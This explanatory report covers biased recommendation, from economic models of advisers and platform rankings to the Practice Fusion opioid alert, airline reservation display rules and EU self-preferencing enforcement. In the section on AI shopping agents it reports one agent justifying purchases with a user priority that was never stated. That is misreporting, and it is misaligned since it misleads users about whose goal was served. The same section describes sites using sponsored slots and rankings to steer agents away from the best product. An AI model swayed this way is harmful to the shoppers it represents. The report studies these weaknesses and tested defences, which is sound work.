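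A bias that applies equally to all products does less damage. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two products who wants the buyer to buy one but doesn't care which. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, so the buyer can believe him. This raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and both sides gain. A seller with a higher margin on one of the products would have a reason to recommend that one.

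### When a biased adviser is worth more than a neutral one

An adviser's bias can also make him more useful. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, argues that a rational decision maker should sometimes seek advice that leans the way she already does, even when it is no easier to get than other advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies the idea to foreign policy and explains that a biased adviser who recommends something unexpected alerts the decision maker to a danger in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

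Suppose a user is 85% sure that product A suits her better than product B. A neutral adviser is right 80% of the time, whichever product is better. If he recommends B, the probability that A is better falls to 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.12), or 59%, so she still buys A. His advice never changes her choice, and she remains right 85% of the time.

Now suppose the adviser is biased towards A. He recommends B in 60% of the cases where B is better, and otherwise recommends A. She can follow a recommendation of B without risk, so she chooses correctly in 85% + 0.6 × 15% = 94% of cases.

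The biased adviser is more useful to her because all his mistakes favor the product she was already leaning toward, so they do not change her choice. He is not simply better informed, since both advisers would be right 80% of the time if A and B were equally likely to be the better product. Suppose an adviser with the opposite bias recommended A in 60% of the cases where A was better and never when B was better. His advice would be useless to her, because A would still be 69% likely to be the better product after he recommended B.

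She gains from the bias only if she knows about it. If she mistook this adviser for the neutral one, she would ignore his recommendations of B and be right only 85% of the time. His reluctance to recommend B must also be reliable, because if he recommended it in more than about 11% of the cases where A was better, she would again do best to ignore him. A search page that gives its top place to whichever seller paid most that week has no consistent bias of this kind, so she learns little from an unexpected top result.

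In these examples the adviser already has his information. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study what motivates him to gather it. In their model, the adviser and the user both want her decision to match an unknown quantity, but they openly disagree about what that quantity is likely to be. The adviser is more likely to find evidence if he works harder, and he can hide evidence but cannot fake it.

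An adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker has two reasons to gather evidence that an adviser who agrees with her lacks. First, he expects the evidence to move her towards his view. For example, if she expects the quantity to be 0, he expects it to be 1, and the evidence is as precise as their initial beliefs, she will move halfway towards whatever value it indicates. He expects it to indicate 1 on average, so he expects to move her decision from 0 to 0.5. Second, he knows that she will take silence as a sign that he is hiding something unwelcome, so he wants to have evidence to show her.

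An adviser who disagrees with the user will sometimes hide evidence against his own view. When the disagreement is small, he hides very little, and the extra effort he makes to persuade her is still worth having. Che and Kartik conclude that a user who can choose from a wide range of advisers should pick one who disagrees with her at least a little. She should also keep the decision for herself, because an adviser who makes the decision no longer needs to persuade anyone.

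This doesn't fully apply to a conflict of interest. An adviser who shares her beliefs but wants a different outcome has no reason to expect the evidence to change her mind in his favor. He still wants to avoid her suspicion, but Che and Kartik find that a slight conflict of interest doesn't necessarily benefit her. Their result also assumes that each side knows the other's opinion.

Listening to two advisers isn't always better than listening to one. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) model a leader with one adviser who shares her politics and another who is better informed but more biased. As the better-informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may stop consulting the like-minded one, because this keeps the better-informed one truthful. She drops the better-informed adviser only when the bias grows further.

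### What it means when a product comes first

A platform can influence a customer's choice without making any claim, by showing one product first. In *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation*, Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr (2026) distinguish two effects of the first position. It steers the customer because looking further takes effort, and it may also inform her because the platform has data on which product suits her.

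The platform in the model sells a familiar product, B, and a new one, A, and earns more on A. B is worth a known amount to the customer. A is worth 1 if it suits her better than B and 0 if it doesn't. The platform knows whether A suits her better, and it chooses a rule for when to show each product first. The customer looks at the first product and either buys it or incurs a search cost to see the other. When she looks at A, she sometimes discovers whether it suits her. Some customers, called captives in the paper, have search costs so high that they always buy whichever product comes first.

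The customer always knows that the platform would rather sell A, but she may not know its rule for ordering products. If the rule is hidden, the platform does best by always showing A first, and she then learns nothing about fit from the position. Other outcomes are possible, including some in which the position is informative, but in those, being shown first is always a sign of a poor fit. If it were a sign of a good fit, the platform would have a second reason to put A first and would do so every time, so the position would no longer be informative. A voluntary norm against using customers' data to order products therefore suits the platform. Customers who believe in the norm infer nothing from the order, so the platform can put A first for everyone.

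If the customer understands the rule, the platform can use it to persuade her. What it does depends on how likely A is to suit her:

- If A is likely enough to suit her, the platform always shows it first, as before.
- If the chance is moderate, it shows B first only to customers whom B suits better, though not to all of them. The first place is then good news about either product, and customers who see A first have just enough reason to stop looking.
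- If the chance is low, it shows A first only to customers whom A does not suit. B in first place then hints that A may be the better product, and customers who can search go on to find it.

Suppose, for example, that B is worth 0.5, searching costs 0.1, looking at A has a one-in-four chance of revealing whether it suits the customer, and one customer in five is a captive. A suits 30% of customers, which is a moderate chance in this example.

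| What customers understand | Share of sales going to A | Average value to a captive | Average value to other customers, after search costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the rule, and A always comes first | 26% | 0.30 | 0.445 |
| The rule for ordering products | 66% | 0.425 | 0.470 |
| The rules for ordering and for written recommendations | 71% | 0.30 | 0.445 |

Transparency about the order helps everyone here, and the platform gains most. If A suited only 10% of customers, transparency would still raise A's share of sales from 22% to 29%, but the average value to a captive would fall from 0.100 to 0.092. Captives would get A only when it did not suit them, and B whenever A would have been better. Other customers would gain very slightly in this case but can lose in others.

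The table's last row comes from a variant in which the platform also writes a recommendation and customers understand how it does so. The platform then puts A first for everyone and uses the recommendation to persuade them. It recommends B only to customers whom B suits better, but it recommends A to many others whom B also suits better. Boleslavsky and colleagues prove that customers then do no better than if they knew nothing about the rule. At a moderate chance, customers gain from a transparent order, but they lose that gain when the platform can also write a recommendation.

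A chatbot that sold the most visible place on the screen and wrote its answers separately would be in much the same position. Its operator might promise that advertisers have no influence on the answers. If it kept that promise and the answers always named the better product, customers who can search would get 0.58 in this example, more than in any row of the table, and captives would still get 0.30. But A's share of sales would be 44%, compared with 71% if the operator slanted the answers, so the operator would have a reason to break the promise. In the model, recommendations make no real difference to the outcome if customers cannot see how they are produced. A promise to keep advertising out of answers is therefore worth much more if someone outside the company can check it.

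Transparency in this model means that the customer fully understands the rule and what it implies about each product. A published list of ranking factors may leave customers understanding much less. The main analysis also fixes what the platform earns on each sale. When the paper lets commissions vary, transparency raises them, because first place is worth more to sellers when it persuades customers.

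Li, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets*, model sellers who set prices and buy advertising after the platform has chosen its ranking rule. They show that a ranking rule that rewards low prices more strongly can raise every price. The stronger reward may shift visits away from more expensive products that offer better service or a better chance of a good match. Shoppers then expect less from further searching and settle for what they have found, so sellers lose fewer customers when they charge more.

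### AI agents on sites built to steer them

A shopper can now send an AI agent to a site in her place. The agent searches, compares products and pays, so she gives up the final choice that a curation tool normally leaves to her. The site still ranks the products, but the ranking now influences her agent instead of her.

In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI shopping agents keep to the user's objective. They built nine imitation marketplaces selling things such as holiday lodging, groceries, trainers and freelance services. Each of the 52 tasks gave the agent a request with firm requirements, such as a price limit, and preferences, such as the lightest laptop with the longest battery life. Of about 70 products in each task, exactly one met all the requirements and was the best on every preference, so the agent never had to guess how the user would weigh one preference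 against another.

Each task came in two versions, one with a neutral site and one in which the site used eight common sales techniques to favour a randomly chosen set of products that never included the best one. The products and prices were the same in both versions, and the site contained no false statements. An agent that looked carefully could find every relevant fact before paying.

Agents from five model families bought the best product in 78.6% of runs on the neutral sites and in 17.3% of runs on the steering sites. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, was the most robust of the five. With its reasoning effort set to low, its rate fell from 91.0% on the neutral sites to 53.8% on the steering sites. In a harder test with 2,112 products spread over 88 pages, the same model on high effort succeeded in 90.0% of runs on the neutral site. It succeeded in none of its 50 runs on the steering site,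 where it bought an acceptable product from the first page every time.

To find out which techniques caused the harm, the researchers turned them on one at a time in the 20 tasks set in a general retail shop. The results below are for GPT-5.6-Sol on low effort, with 60 runs per row.

| Technique | Runs in which the agent bought the best product |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Sponsored products near the top of the results | 63.3% |
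| Default ranking that puts favoured products first | 75.0% |
| Part of the price appears only later | 83.3% |
| Add-ons, bundles or upgrades selected in advance | 90.0% |
| Discount labels and reference prices | 93.3% |
| Extra steps to reach other products or undo a choice | 95.0% |
| Badges and prominent reviews | 96.7% |
| Low-stock and popularity notices | 98.3% |
| All eight | 51.7% |

The two techniques that did the most harm both control what the agent sees first. Laws against self-preferencing address one of them, ranking that favours certain products. Sponsored placement alone did about three quarters as much damage as all eight techniques together, which suggests that the techniques largely exploit the same weakness. The figures in the lower rows are less certain. For example, the figure for low-stock notices reflects one failure in 60 runs, which could easily be chance.

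Being seen more often explains only part of the effect. In a separate test, CAVEAT moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot. Before the move, agents opened the product's page in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. After the move, they bought it in 48 of 60. The economic models assume a user who knows about a bias and adjusts for it, but these agents treated the product more favourably even though they could read the label marking the slot as sponsored.

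An agent can also change the user's objective without any influence from the site. When a request named two preferences without ranking them, GPT-5.6-Sol tended to favour whichever came first. It bought the product that was best on the first-named preference, among those it had looked at, in 45 of 50 runs with one word order and 41 of 50 with the other. Its explanations referred to a priority the user had never stated.

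More capable models did better. On the retail tasks, several models up to GPT-5 never bought the best product from the steering site, while GPT-5.6-Sol bought it in 51.7% of runs on low effort and 90.0% on high effort. High effort did not help with the large catalogue, though, because the agent still stopped on the first page.

The researchers then changed the procedure that the agents follow. Before browsing, the agent writes a fixed record of the user's requirements and preferences. Before paying, it can call a checking tool that requires it to justify why it has searched enough and whether any missing fact could still change the result. This raised GPT-5.6-Sol's success on the large catalogue from 0% to 80.0%, and the smaller GPT-5.6-Terra's success on the retail tasks from 11.7% to 66.7%. When the agents received the same advice as written instructions, their success rates were only 13.3%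 and 30.0%, respectively. Most of the gain on the large catalogue came from the checking tool, which reached 66.7% by itself, compared with 6.7% for the written record alone. The new procedure made runs take about 2.6 times as long.

Smaller models gained much less. Qwen3.5-27B is an open model that people could run on their own equipment. On a set of retail tasks, it reached only 4.2% with the new procedure and 22.9% after further training. For now, a shopper who wants an agent that resists steering would do better to rent a large model than to run a small one.

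The fall from 78.6% to 17.3% does not measure how often agents fail on real shopping sites, because the steering sites use all eight techniques at once and never favour the best product. A real shop will sometimes promote what the customer would have chosen anyway. The main measure also counts a near miss as a failure, so it does not show how much worse the purchases were. Li and colleagues did not test human shoppers, so it is unclear whether people would have done better or worse than the agents.

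An agent might also learn which platforms to distrust. In *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which a user's agent asks several platforms for an offer and ranks the replies. A third of the platforms described their products in confident, one-sided language, without inventing any features. The agent ranked their offers first 73–78% of the time. When it kept a record of whether each platform's earlier claims had matched the user's experience, that share fell to 36–41%. Users also more often bought the target item, which a real customer had rated highly. Calvert's argument depends on the user knowing her adviser's bias, and the record gave the agent a way to learn about the platforms' biases.

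Language models played the users as well as the agents in that study, so it shows little about how people would react to the same offers. But people may be open to the same kind of influence. Hong and colleagues cite controlled studies in which persuasive wording made human participants more likely to choose options worth less to them.

Asking several platforms at once also helped because the target item was among the offers in nearly nine tenths of cases, compared with about one fifth when the user had to commit to a single platform first. But adding more platforms made the agent less likely to shortlist the item, because there were more offers for the same few places.

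Whether an agent can do any of this depends partly on technical standards that the user has no say in. Gamba and colleagues point to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data. The AI company Anthropic released it in late 2024, and the other major providers adopted it within a year. Anthropic has since donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. A board of platform providers makes the Agentic AI Foundation's decisions, and organisations that represent users have no formal standing there.

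## The opioid alert in Practice Fusion's medical records software

Doctors also depend on software whose rules they had no part in writing. In January 2020 Practice Fusion, a San Francisco maker of electronic health records software, admitted taking nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer for an alert intended to raise the manufacturer's sales. Two court documents describe how that aim was carried from the sales pitch into the alert doctors saw. Practice Fusion accepted the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) as true. The department's *Information* (2020) sets out the charges and includes further allegations that the company did not admit.

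### What Practice Fusion sold

Clinical decision support is the part of a records system that prompts the doctor based on a patient's data, such as with a reminder to run a test or a list of treatments to consider. The doctor still decides, so the software is a curation tool. Practice Fusion generally gave its records software to healthcare providers for free, and tens of thousands of them used it. The company made some of its money by charging drug companies for alerts.

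The court documents call the opioid manufacturer "Pharma Co. X". Reuters identified it as Purdue Pharma, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020). *Health Care Software Firm Fined $145M in Opioid Scheme With Drug Companies* (Mann, 2020) reported that Purdue declined to confirm its involvement. The manufacturer sold extended-release opioids, which carry a greater risk of overdose and death than immediate-release ones. The approved label of its leading product reserved the drug for pain that needed daily, round-the-clock, long-term opioid treatment and had no adequate alternative treatment. Public concern about opioids had led doctors to prescribe lower doses, and Practice Fusion offered its software as a way to counteract this.

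The two companies first discussed an alert that would help doctors screen patients for a history of substance abuse, but they did not pursue it. In 2015 Practice Fusion pitched an alert aimed at patients who had never taken opioids and at patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less profitable for the manufacturer. Practice Fusion's director of national accounts estimated that the alert would add 2,777 patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in opioid revenue. The company knew it was unlawful to sell alerts based on their expected return, so the director told colleagues to leave the figures out of the written proposal and explain them to the client in person.

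The March 2016 contract was worth $959,700, of which $815,100 was for the alert and the rest for an analysis of past data. According to the charges, the manufacturer split the cost equally among the marketing budgets of its three opioid brands. Under the contract, the project had to follow national guidelines and could not encourage use of the manufacturer's products.

### From a pain score to a list of treatments

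The alert went live on 6 July 2016 and had three parts:

1. The first encouraged the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. The second suggested a questionnaire called the Brief Pain Inventory, which asks how bad the pain is and how it affects the patient. It appeared if the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in the previous three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain.
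3. The third called for a follow-up plan. It appeared if the patient had scored 4 or more twice within four months, or if a patient with chronic pain had completed the questionnaire.

Following one prompt's suggestion could therefore trigger the next. The last prompt led to a drop-down menu with ten entries in alphabetical order, including physical therapy and other non-drug treatment, non-opioid painkillers such as paracetamol, referral to a pain specialist, surgery and "pain resolved". The seventh entry was opioid therapy, with short-acting and extended-release opioids listed together in brackets.

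The sponsor gained from which options were on the menu and how often doctors saw it. Unlike the rankings in CAVEAT, the order of the options did not benefit the sponsor.

### Where the sponsor's objective entered

The manufacturer first influenced the alert through the choice of medical sources. In April 2016 it asked Practice Fusion to take the treatment options from an article on opioid abuse in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and to add opioids. The article included a warning that it was not meant as instruction in treating chronic pain, and it described the benefits of opioids as much more doubtful for chronic pain than for acute pain. A month earlier, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had published a guideline recommending other treatments over opioids for chronic pain. Under the guideline, doctors were to start patients who needed an opioid on an immediate-release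 one, and to consider extended-release opioids only for severe, continuous pain in patients who had already taken immediate-release ones daily for at least a week. People at both companies read the guideline while designing the alert but left out its recommendations.

The sponsor also influenced the triggers. According to the charges, its marketing staff chose the questionnaire, helped to define chronic pain and had to approve the alert's logic. One of the sponsor's doctors had noted that the questionnaire could increase the use of extended-release opioids. The criteria were too loose for such drugs. A patient who sprained an ankle in May and had a toothache in July, and rated the pain 5 each time, would qualify for a menu that offered extended-release opioids, although neither pain was constant or lasting. But the criteria were narrower than the federal quality measure attached to the contract,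 which required a follow-up plan whenever an assessment found pain.

Some of the alert's wording came from marketers. In January 2016 the manufacturer's director of online marketing asked for a box for doctors to record that they had started an extended-release opioid, because this might prompt them to reassess the patient later. Practice Fusion then added these drugs to the draft alert as a treatment option. Its chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain or prescribing these drugs, approved the change.

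The menu departed from accepted practice mainly by not ranking its treatments. Medical guidelines rank treatments, so an unranked list leaves out much of what they recommend. A list based on the CDC guideline would have excluded extended-release opioids for a patient with moderate pain who had never taken an opioid. The alert also omitted the safeguards in the journal article, such as screening for addiction and checking the prescription monitoring database.

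The same technology can serve the opposite aim. *User Interaction Alerts*, a set of example designs based on the CDC's 2022 guideline, includes a prompt recommending that doctors who are starting a patient on opioids prescribe an immediate-release opioid instead of an extended-release one.

### How many prescriptions it added

By the end of November 2016, the alert had appeared during 21 million visits by 7.5 million patients to 97,000 healthcare providers. By the time Practice Fusion removed it in spring 2019, it had appeared about 230 million times.

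Practice Fusion admitted that providers who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. Prosecutors concluded from this difference that the alert had caused tens of thousands of additional prescriptions. The company did not admit that figure, and the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) required it to do so only if it broke the agreement.

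The estimate could be too high. Pain triggered the alert, so doctors with many patients in pain would have seen it more often and would probably have prescribed more opioids anyway. An internal document at the manufacturer mentions a test group and a control group, which would make the comparison more convincing, but the charges do not describe how doctors were assigned to them. Even 90,000 extra prescriptions would be about one for every 2,500 alerts, and less than one per provider over nearly three years. An effect of that size can do a great deal of harm in total without any doctor noticing a change in her own prescribing.

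The two companies presented a more favourable result in a poster at a public symposium, reporting that the share of care plans that included opioids had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. But doctors who received the alert were recording thousands more plans each month, so the number of plans with opioids could have risen while the share fell. The poster did not cover actual prescriptions of extended-release opioids or mention that the sponsor wanted to increase them.

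### The doctor's aim and the patient's

The alert's two users were the doctor, who read it and chose from the menu, and the patient, who supplied the pain score and took whatever the doctor prescribed. A doctor normally wants the software to help her treat the patient well, and the patient wants relief without undue risk. The sponsor replaced both aims with its own, which was to increase sales. The patient bore the risk of addiction and overdose and probably never saw the alert, whereas the doctor could ignore it and got the software for free.

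The extra risk may not have come with better pain relief. In December 2016 Practice Fusion told the manufacturer that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids reported less pain, the lowest figure for any treatment it compared. This is weak evidence against the drugs, because the patients who received them may have had the most stubborn pain. The companies still kept the alert, although the finding gave them no medical reason to.

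### Which laws applied

The federal Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully take payment for recommending, or arranging for, the purchase of anything a federal health programme may pay for. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, paid for some of the prescriptions. The crime is taking the payment, so prosecutors did not have to prove that the alert had harmed any patient. The law is much stricter than the rules for ordinary commerce, where a shop may openly sell the top place in its search results.

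Prosecutors charged Practice Fusion with taking kickbacks and conspiring to do so. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* described this as the first criminal action against a records vendor. Prosecutors agreed to defer the prosecution for three years and to drop the charges if the company kept to the agreement. The company paid a criminal fine of $25.4 million and gave up the $959,700 it had received. The remaining $118.6 million settled civil claims, including some about thirteen other alerts that drug companies had sponsored. Mann reported that the settlement spared the company's executives from prosecution, but the agreement protects only the company.

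The civil claims also concerned false certification. The government paid doctors to use records software that met federal standards, and an authorised body certified the products that met them. The government accused Practice Fusion of concealing that some versions could not export patients' records in the required way and did not use standard medical vocabularies. It alleged that doctors who relied on the certificate unknowingly made false claims for the payments. These accusations were unrelated to the pain alert, and the civil settlement included no further admissions, according to Crowell & Moring's *Practice Fusion Settlement Highlights Government's Increasing Focus on Health Information Technology Certification*.

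### Why the sponsorship stayed hidden

The alert would have looked harmless to a doctor, according to Bloomberg's *Electronic health records company played a part in pushing opioids* (2020). The menu named no brand, but the manufacturer had 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids and would still gain from almost any growth in that market. Doctors had no sign of a bias, so they could not discount the advice as users do in the economic models.

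Certification offered little protection. The certifier had to check whether the software could perform required functions, and Practice Fusion allegedly deceived it even about those. The certifier would have needed the companies' emails to uncover the sponsor's purpose.

One of the manufacturer's lawyers raised concerns in December 2016, after learning that the alert had not had a proper legal review, and considered pausing it. Practice Fusion sent documents for a belated review, but they did not explain the alert's commercial aim, and the alert continued. When federal investigators later demanded records, Practice Fusion repeatedly told them that it had found nothing troubling. It began to cooperate fully only in spring 2019, when prosecutors were ready to charge it.

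The agreement required Practice Fusion to publish the underlying documents on a website and have an independent oversight organisation approve any sponsored alert before doctors saw it. Prosecutors later alleged that the company had denied the overseer adequate access to information and witnesses, left some of the overseer's expenses unpaid, and failed to replace it after it resigned. Practice Fusion denied breaking the agreement. According to the Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*, it settled the dispute in March 2022 by paying $200,000 and accepting an eleven-week extension of the agreement, including the duty to publish the documents, to April 2023.

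### Disclosure rules in 2025 and 2026

For a short time, federal rules required more openness about some of these tools. In January 2024, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, published new criteria for decision support (ONC, 2024). From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis warning, had to show users 31 facts about it. These included who built it, who paid for it, what data it learned from and how well it worked, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

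ONC's final rule of October 2026 ends both requirements, the label and the risk-management duty, from 28 December 2026. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains, but the final rule removes 14. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the label, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination. Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the label, and some pointed out that its real readers were the hospital staff who buy and check software. Nonalgorithmic adds that many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review.

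The label would probably not have covered the pain alert, which used fixed thresholds instead of a model trained on data. It is less clear what simple alerts like this one must now disclose. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists the provisions on displaying source information among those removed, but describes the change as concerning predictive tools.

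A truthful funding disclosure would have helped in this case. The contract listed the manufacturer as the funder, and an opioid company's name beside a pain alert would have given doctors reason to be suspicious. But the disclosure would not have told them that the company measured success by prescriptions.

Hospitals can still demand the same information in their purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A small practice that uses free software has much less bargaining power. The kickback law still protects it, but only if investigators find the payment. Practice Fusion's alert ran for nearly three years before prosecutors were ready to bring charges.

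## Airline reservation screens and rules against favouring one's own products

Unlike Practice Fusion, which concealed what its alert was for, American Airlines was open about why its booking system favoured its own flights. From the mid-1970s, travel agents looked up and booked flights on terminals supplied by airlines, and the airline that owned the system could list its own flights first. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that this preferential display, and the market share it brought, was the competitive reason for building the system.

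### How the owner's flights came first

The reservation systems grew out of the airlines' internal records of seats and bookings. Travel agencies sold tickets for many airlines, and a separate terminal for each would have meant learning several sets of commands and keeping duplicate accounts. According to *Distribution at American Airlines (A)*, a business case study, agencies therefore wanted one system that could book every airline. The airlines that owned the systems added their competitors' flights. Agents could then book United's flights on American's Sabre and American's flights on United's Apollo, so each airline depended on screens that its competitors controlled.

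A busy route had more flights than would fit on one screen, so the software had to rank them. Suppose a customer wants to leave at 9:00, and the software ranks flights by how close their departure is to that time. If it adds an hour to the gap for any airline other than the system's owner, a rival's 9:10 flight counts as 70 minutes away and appears below the owner's 10:00 flight. The travel agent can still find the 9:10 flight by reading further down the list.

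The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that many travel agents sold from the first screen, if not from its first line. They often had a customer waiting on the telephone who could not see the display. The AI shopping agents in CAVEAT similarly favoured the first page.

The airlines that owned the reservation systems argued, in essence, that they had paid for them and were entitled to a return. A supermarket makes the same argument when it puts its own coffee at eye level. But unlike a shopper, who knows whose supermarket she is in, an airline passenger thought she was asking an independent agent. The bias also moved the best flight down the list whenever another airline operated it. Song and colleagues' result does not support that kind of misalignment, which demotes the user's favourite option.

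### What the 1984 rule required

In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines until it closed at the end of that year, banned biased displays. A court upheld the rules, and the Department of Transportation took them over and readopted them in 1992, according to its *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004).

The ban left open what the systems should optimise. Under the Department of Transportation's *Airline Computer Reservations Systems* (2011), the part of the federal code that contained the ban, a system could order flights by any feature of the service, such as journey time, if it treated all airlines alike. It could not use any factor directly or indirectly related to an airline's identity. This rule would allow ranking by departure time alone but not the hour's penalty in the example above.

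Reservation systems also had to disclose their current ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked. Rival airlines were well placed to use this information because they knew their own timetables, could run a search and compare the result with the published formula, and lost money if the ranking was wrong. Few users of a search engine or a feed have had anything comparable, although X now publishes its weights.

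Airlines soon found ways to rank well under neutral criteria. In 1986 Delta accused American of keeping two timetables for competitive routes, one with the actual journey times and another, used by Sabre, with shorter ones. A shorter journey time moved a flight higher in the display. If the accusation was right, American could improve its flights' placement by changing the input data, without changing the formula.

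The criteria themselves could also favour large airlines. For example, a system that adds an hour to every journey with a change of airline will rank a single-airline connection of five hours and twenty minutes above a two-airline connection of four hours and fifty minutes. The penalty applies to everyone and is reasonable, since passengers may find it easier to stay with one airline. But an airline with a large network can offer far more single-airline connections than a small one can.

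The Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) addressed this problem. It required each system to offer at least one display that gave no preference to single-airline connections. Every display also had to treat journey time as a significant factor or else list single-plane flights ahead of connections. The department had started by banning one input to the ranking and was now prescribing part of the objective.

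### Why the rule ended, and what followed

The rules required the Department of Transportation to review whether they were still needed. It began the review in 1997 and published its proposals in 2002 in *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations; Statements of General Policy*. By the time it decided, the US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, which removed the original reason for bias. Airlines were also selling more tickets online, where travellers and agents could check what a screen had left out. In January 2004 the department ended most of the rules but kept the ban on display bias for a transition period ending on 31 July.

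Flight listings did not become neutral when airlines stopped owning the reservation systems. In early 2011 Sabre, by then independent, was in a dispute with American, which wanted agencies to connect to it directly. Sabre changed the order in which some of American's flights appeared. According to Travolution's *Sabre joins American Airlines row*, Sabre told agents that displays in the European Union and Canada would stay the same because those markets still regulated them. This difference is good evidence that the rules had limited how systems ordered flights. The dispute also shows that a reservation company can have a reason to demote an airline without owning a competing one.

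Large airlines now protect themselves with contract clauses that require a fair and neutral display, as Cranky Flier's *American Sues Sabre to Stop Being Biased and Sloppy* notes. In 2021 American sued Sabre, relying on such a clause in an agreement dating back to 1998. It claimed that Sabre's new display showed Delta's extra-legroom product more clearly than American's own bundles (Skift, 2021). An airline that Sabre could do without would have more trouble getting such a clause.

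The Department of Transportation's *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections III* (2016) brought back a weaker version of the rule, which forbids flight displays from favouring particular airlines without disclosing the bias. Users must then correct for it themselves. The economic models suggest that they can if they know how large the bias is, but a notice that the order is not neutral discloses only that the bias exists.

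### Google Search and Article 6(5)

The European Union's Digital Markets Act applies the same idea as the airline rule to very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. It also requires ranking conditions to be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. These duties have applied to Google Search since March 2024.

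On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking rules against favouring its own products. The Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) covers Google's services for shopping, flights, trains, lodging, local places, translation, sports results and games. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* describes the Commission's three-part test: Google offers a service that is distinct from web search and appears on the results page, other companies offer similar services that also appear there, and Google treats its own better.

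Much of the dispute was about what counts as a distinct service. Google argued that a search engine may answer in any format, so a box of hotels with prices and a map is simply a good search result. The Commission looked at what users can do in the box, and considered it a comparison service if they can filter and compare offers on the results page with a view to buying. It also looked at where the content came from. Google fills its sports panel mainly with data licensed from selected suppliers and writes its own solitaire game, so neither comes from searching the web.

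The Commission interprets ranking as covering every form of prominence, including pictures, the amount of information shown and the buttons a user can press, which is much broader than the order of lines on a Sabre screen. A hotel comparison site might come first among the ordinary links and still be less prominent than a large interactive map above them. Google also may not, without justification, make rivals become its business partners to get equal space, because that turns them into suppliers of Google's own service.

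The Commission did not have to prove harm. When Google objected that there was no evidence of harm to users or competitors, the Commission replied that its assessment under the Act does not depend on effects. The gatekeeper has to demonstrate that it complies. This makes the law easier to enforce, but it also means that the decision does not establish whether searchers were worse off.

Google could comply by giving similar services the same prominence or by removing the prominence of its own. The Commission gave it 60 days to do so, after which it could face periodic penalties of up to 5% of worldwide turnover. The fine was about 0.13% of its parent company's annual turnover, against a maximum of 10%. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) described changes that Google was already testing for services such as hotels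 and flights as substantial progress.

Google introduced a new layout on 8 September. For a hotel search, for example, the page highlights one specialised search service at the top and two more below it with fewer details. A row of individual businesses appears below these, without features such as live prices. Foo reports in *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results* (Reuters) that Google's algorithm decides the rankings. The law has thus changed who may take the top position, but Google still chooses among the candidates by its own objective.

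Google called this the largest reduction in quality in the search engine's history. It said tests with millions of European users had found high dissatisfaction, with people retyping queries to find what they wanted. It also said earlier changes had cut free, direct booking traffic to European businesses by 30%. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*, points out that every figure behind the warning comes from Google. Google has an obvious interest in the result, but it is also the only party that could have run a test on that scale.

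Other companies on the page do not all want the same thing. Comparison sites such as Booking.com want Google's own boxes out of their way, while a hotel may prefer a box that sends guests straight to its own website. Rail, airline and hospitality groups welcomed the decision for its legal clarity, but in a *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) they said the central unresolved issue was how Google should comply in practice. The decision does not cover Google's AI-written answers. Google has proposed ways to apply the same principles to them, and the Commission was still discussing its proposals in July.

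### Auditing Amazon's own brands

A marketplace that sells its own brands has the same conflict of interest as an airline that owned a booking system, and outsiders can measure some of its effects. *Recommender systems and competitive harm* (Pires et al., 2025) lists several empirical studies of self-preferencing. In one of them, *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay asked a panel of shoppers to install a browser extension that recorded the search results they saw, along with each product's position and characteristics.

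Amazon's brands ranked higher than products that were similar in the characteristics the researchers could observe. The advantage was substantial, at 30% to 60% of the boost that other sellers get by paying for sponsored placement.

In *Amazon Self-Preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, Waldfogel (2024) found that the ranking advantage of Amazon's own products fell from about 30 positions to about 20 shortly after the company was designated a gatekeeper under the Act. The ranks of other major brands did not change. The timing suggests that the law had some effect, but the advantage also shrank outside Europe, where the Act does not apply. Amazon may have changed one worldwide system, or it may have had another reason.

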